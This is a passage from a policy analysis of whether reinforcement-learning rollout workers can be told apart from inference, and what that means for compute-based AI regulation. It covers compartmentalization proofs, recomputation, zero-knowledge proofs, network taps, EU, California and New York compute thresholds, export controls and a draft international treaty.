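Recomputation on an approved model requires someone to decide which models to approve. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes checking a more general property, whether the workload is compartmentalized. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic can be divided into pairs of inputs and outputs, where each input and output is small and each output can be computed from its input with a limited amount of computation. The model and the software don't count as inputs, because the operator commits to them in advance and may not change them.

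Inference has this property because each answer depends only on the fixed model and its own prompt. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 MB at two bytes per token. Reuter and colleagues argue that frontier training can't have this property. The final weights depend on all the training data, and a trillion tokens would take up 2 TB.

Dividing the training into small steps doesn't solve this, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. To reproduce a single step, the overseer would need the current weights and the optimizer state. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure for ordinary training, these come to 512 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model, about 256,000 times the size of the million-token prompt.

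The overseer could test these conditions without seeing the operator's program or model. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to get round them. This claim doesn't automatically cover a modest reinforcement learning run on an existing model.

Whether a rollout worker's outputs follow from fixed weights and a short prompt depends on what counts as fixed. For a single worker running one version of the policy, they do, as a commercial model's answers do. If the overseer let the operator commit to a new model every ten minutes, the worker would pass the check each time.

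If the operator may commit only once, the worker fails after the first update, because its rollouts then depend on a delivery of weights that the commitment didn't include, and that delivery counts as input. A sparse update of 1.9 GB is about 950 times the size of a million-token prompt. The compressed adapter gradients that Li and colleagues tested are only 2.3 MB each, close to the size of that prompt. But a rollout depends on every delivery since the commitment, so the overseer has to add up their sizes, and 50 deliveries would total 115 MB.

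The trainer and the workers together don't have the property either. If the boundary encloses both, practice problems enter and only the finished model leaves. That output is 64 GB, and producing it took all the computation in the run. If the operator keeps the model inside and uses it to answer customers, each answer also depends on the whole run, because nobody could reproduce the answer from the original model and the customer's prompt alone.

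Like recomputation, compartmentalization therefore catches a rollout fleet because the fleet's weights change and the new weights can't be derived from the fixed model and a small input. Compartmentalization would let the operator keep its model secret, but it still needs a rule about how often the operator may commit to a new model.

### Secrecy, cost and models that change for good reasons

Recomputation needs the prompts, the answers and the weights, which are among the most sensitive data an AI company has. In Cankaya's working paper, this data never leaves the site. At least three separate sets of computers repeat the work in the isolated room, one trusted by the operator, one by the overseer and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if it matches across all of them. The overseer's equipment would still process the operator's secrets, so Cankaya considers almost any leak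 from this room unacceptable.

Confidential computing is another way to protect the data. According to FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also require trust in the chip's manufacturer and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

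An operator could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret parts. The operator could prove that an answer came from the weights it had committed to, and the overseer could confirm, without receiving the weights, that they had not changed. The difficulty is that proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, a pass that normally takes well under a second.

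Sampling makes that more manageable, because only some of the passes have to be proved. Proving 3,000 such passes would take about 28 days on one A100, or about one day on 28 of them. Larger models would take longer, and the proofs would also have to reproduce the GPU's rounding if the results had to match exactly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the method can be practical even for training at the largest scale, which earlier analyses had doubted.

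The taps themselves would be fairly cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and tapping the fast links between chips about 0.2–1.5%. The links between chips carry too much data to record in full. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a tap on a 100 GB/s connection would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so the overseer would have to sample the traffic or process it as it passed.

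The operator would also have to keep everything the taps had hashed for as long as the overseer might ask for it. The streaming server in the earlier example would produce about 35 GB a day. Besides prompts and answers, a real connection carries a lot of other traffic, including administrators' sessions, software downloads and messages between machines, and someone has to explain that too.

Changing how companies release models may be harder than installing the equipment. A fixed list of approved weights would catch a rollout worker, but it would also block a lot of ordinary business. A service that hosts customers' LoRA adapters may receive many new ones every day, and Cursor's Tab and Composer would each need approval for several new versions a day. Cankaya suggests that models might have to pass a standard set of safety tests before joining the list. If the tests took a day, neither Cursor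 product could keep learning from its users at its current pace.

The operator could instead register each new version without waiting for approval. The overseer would then know which weights produced each answer and how often they changed, and could ask about any model that changed unusually often. Registration would not restrict adapters or frequent releases, but it would also let rollout workers continue if the operator registered every version of the policy. Limiting the number of new versions would restrict rollout workers. At one version a week, a run that needed 400 versions would take nearly eight years. That limit would also stop Tab's daily updates, because Tab improves by the same process.

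## Rules that depend on telling training from inference

A cap on new model versions would be a new kind of rule. Existing laws mostly impose extra duties on a developer once training a model has taken more than a set number of operations. The developer therefore needs to know whether rollouts count toward that number, and anyone checking the total needs to find the rollouts.

### Whether rollouts count as training compute

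EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell the provider to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The provider here is the company that puts the model on the market, not the cloud company that hosts it.

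The passage on what to count doesn't mention rollouts, but it does cover synthetic data. If the data isn't public, the provider must include the "forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data". In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Rollouts very likely fall under the same rule. Wasted rollouts should count too, including those the system abandons and groups in which every answer was correct.

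Evaluations don't count, and neither does training a reward model (a model that scores answers), but the Commission doesn't explain whether running the reward model during training counts. For a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, the provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is debatable whether generation contributes directly. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

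Products such as Cursor's Tab are harder to classify. The law itself describes the training compute total as covering work done to improve a model "prior to deployment", but Tab's rollouts come from customers using a deployed version. The Commission's general rule is broad enough to include them because they contribute to the next version. Including them, however, would count part of the company's ordinary serving as training compute.

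*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to counting the compute spent generating synthetic data, arguing that it has no direct connection with what ends up in a large pretraining run. That may be fair for pretraining data, but it is a poor argument for leaving out rollouts, because a trainer has to use them soon after they are generated.

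California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations and count reinforcement learning toward it. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the same list for California's SB 53. New York's legislature took the wording almost directly from California, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In doing so, it dropped a cost-based test and a test covering models distilled from a frontier model. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

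The RAISE Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning without defining the phrase. Reading it to mean only the updates seems strained, because the updates can't happen without the rollouts. But a developer could claim that it does, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

In both states, the developer has to count the compute. Companies that only host other people's models aren't frontier developers under the New York act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company like Fireworks would therefore have no duty to count the rollouts it generates for a customer. The customer would have to add them to its own total, along with the compute used to train any existing model it started from. If another company trained that model, the customer may have to guess how much compute that took.

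### How far the total moves

The European Commission lets providers estimate their total from the model's design or from their use of hardware. For the first method it gives the usual approximation for pretraining, 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In reinforcement learning, that covers the updates but not the generation, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the workers generate G tokens, the total is

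C ≈ 6PD + 2PG

Counting the rollouts therefore raises the reinforcement learning total by a fraction G / (3D). If the trainer uses every token once, the increase is a third. If the system discards 60% of its tokens, G is 2.5 times D and the increase is 83%. One of the SemiAnalysis runs discarded roughly that share of its rollouts.

The effect on the developer's total depends on how much of that total went into reinforcement learning. The last column of the table uses 5.7, the highest ratio of rollouts to requested batch size in the run that Gao and colleagues measured.

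| Share of the total from reinforcement learning updates, before counting rollouts | Increase if G = D | Increase if G = 2.5D | Increase if G = 5.7D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 19% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% | 95% |
| 100% | 33% | 83% | 190% |

Suppose a developer has counted 9 × 10^25 operations without rollouts, and 30% of them went into reinforcement learning updates. If every generated token was used in training, adding the rollouts brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold in California and New York. If the workers generated 2.5 tokens for each one used, the total is about 1.13 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Agent tasks would raise the total further, because the workers also process tool results and earlier turns.

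The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. An estimate that left out the rollouts would stay within that margin in five of the six cases in the table's first two rows. The margin allows for uncertainty and presumably doesn't excuse leaving out a known part of the total. But a regulator who looked only at the size of the error couldn't tell a deliberate omission from ordinary uncertainty.

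The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For rollout workers, the result depends almost entirely on utilisation. Olmo 3's workers ran for 68,500 GPU-hours. If each chip had the peak speed of an H100, 989 trillion operations a second, the total would be 1.2 × 10^23 operations at 50% utilisation, the figure in the Commission's worked examples, and 1.2 × 10^22 at 5%. The lower figure may well be closer because decode spends so much time waiting for memory, but a chip can still register as busy while it waits.

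Rollouts usually take a larger share of the GPU-hours than of the operations, so a rule that counts GPU-hours misses a larger share of the total if rollouts are left out.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates of the total had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether that means the rollouts or only the updates, and this could affect whether the law covers a model slightly under the threshold.

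### What an outsider has to see

The table compares what different kinds of rule require someone outside the company to observe.

| Kind of rule | What an outsider has to see | If rollouts pass as serving |
|---|---|---|
| The developer counts its own training compute | The developer's records, if anyone checks | An honest count is unaffected, but an audit of the servers comes out too low |
| The cloud provider reports large training runs | Which rented machines are training | The provider reports the trainer at most |
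| Export or remote-access control on who may use advanced chips | The type of chip, its location and its user | No effect |
| Export or remote-access control on what the chips may do | The use of the chips after the sale or rental | The control misses the workers |
| A treaty that bans large training but allows inference | Every large cluster and what it is doing | Inspectors undercount the run, or miss it if the trainer is hidden too |
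| Duties based on a developer's size or a model's capabilities | Revenue or test results | No effect |

Self-reporting works without any detector because the developer knows which of its machines feed a trainer, but it gives outsiders very little to check. Under the RAISE Act, the public report on a new model must include details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. The state office in charge can decide what else large developers must file, so it could ask them to report total training compute and how they counted rollouts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds the same weakness in the EU, UK and former US systems, none of which had an independent technical way to verify developers' figures.

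The rescinded US Executive Order 14110 also required reports from cloud companies with clusters that had a capacity above 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that capacity would take 100,000 chips, each performing 1,000 trillion operations a second. Applying this test did not require identifying the workload, but rollout workers scattered over many sites would not have formed such a cluster.

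*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. This would count all rollout generation, at least within one provider, but it would also flag every busy chatbot.

Export controls depend on the distinction between training and inference only if they restrict use. A ban on selling a certain chip to a certain buyer applies whatever the buyer plans to do with it. A licence that let a foreign customer run models but not train them would be much harder to enforce, because someone would have to check how the chips were used after the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the existing US controls provide no way to do that. If the customer ran only rollout workers and the trainer was in another country, the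 customer might be complying with the letter of the licence. The licence could close that gap by covering any computation that contributes to training, as the EU's definition does, but that wouldn't help an inspector find the rollout workers.

The draft treaty in the table comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

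The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include reinforcement learning and self-play. Rollouts presumably belong to such a process, but the definition doesn't name them, and a government could argue that a worker generating rollouts doesn't optimise any parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 10^23 operations are enough for updates on about 520 billion tokens. If rollouts count towards the total and the workers generate 2.5 tokens for each one used, the same budget covers updates on only about 280 billion.

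Chip monitoring under the draft starts by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and a rollout worker passes because it appears to be running an existing model. This hardly matters if the developer has declared the run, because the developer must then hand over the training code and data, and the code should show where the rollouts come from. Undeclared runs are harder to catch. The draft requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations, so at that rate they would reach the 10^23 limit in about ten weeks. The treaty would therefore need a way to detect the workers as well as the trainer, such as checking that the weights on declared inference servers stay the same.

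### Whether the distinction can carry regulation

Rahman and Tajdari are the most optimistic about detection. They think it structurally favours the defender, but their argument depends on how much energy the backward pass uses, so it applies to the trainer and not to the rollout workers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious and warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable. This has arguably happened already for runs with separate rollout workers, at least for someone who can observe only one machine.

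In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose several layers of checks, including people and inspections, so that a treaty could survive the failure of any one of them. Scher and colleagues also want interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. Interviews and whistleblowers are well suited to detecting rollouts, because an engineer on the project knows what the rollout workers are for, regardless of what power readings show. But nobody can give a detection rate for whistleblowers, and a government running a secret project would choose its staff carefully.

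Another proposal classifies compute by its purpose rather than by whether it is used for training or inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its GPU-hours and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how many went into making models more capable. A third party would audit the figures. Rollouts come under "internal inference", but a company would gain nothing by calling them inference, because inference that helps train a more capable model still counts as capabilities work.

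The log also records whether a customer's request is later used in training, which no measurement of a server could show for a product like Tab. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 19% of its compute on serving ordinary customer requests and another 2% on customer requests that it also learns from.

The scheme then depends entirely on the log being accurate. A company could defeat it by logging rollouts as customer traffic, and because the scheme counts GPU-hours, the error could be large. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company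 allocates its compute, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

Others would base duties on the developer or the model rather than the workload. New York already does this in part, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. An evaluator who tests the finished model doesn't need to know which machines generated its rollouts.

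The compute threshold is also in dispute. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, thinks regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and is about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure implies that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

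The problem of counting rollouts would remain under a lower threshold. It would matter less for the largest models, which would exceed the threshold anyway, and more for companies that do a lot of reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers use it, with other measurements, to set common limits. A limit on loss alone wouldn't require anyone to identify a rollout worker. But it wouldn't reflect what the model learned from rollouts, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make the model much better at programming or science.

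Tests of the finished model would detect those gains, but only after training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settled for counting operations because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They argue that once a model exists that is dangerous to run, governments have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. Running such a model on a rollout worker would then require permission, whether or not anyone could show that the output was going to a trainer.
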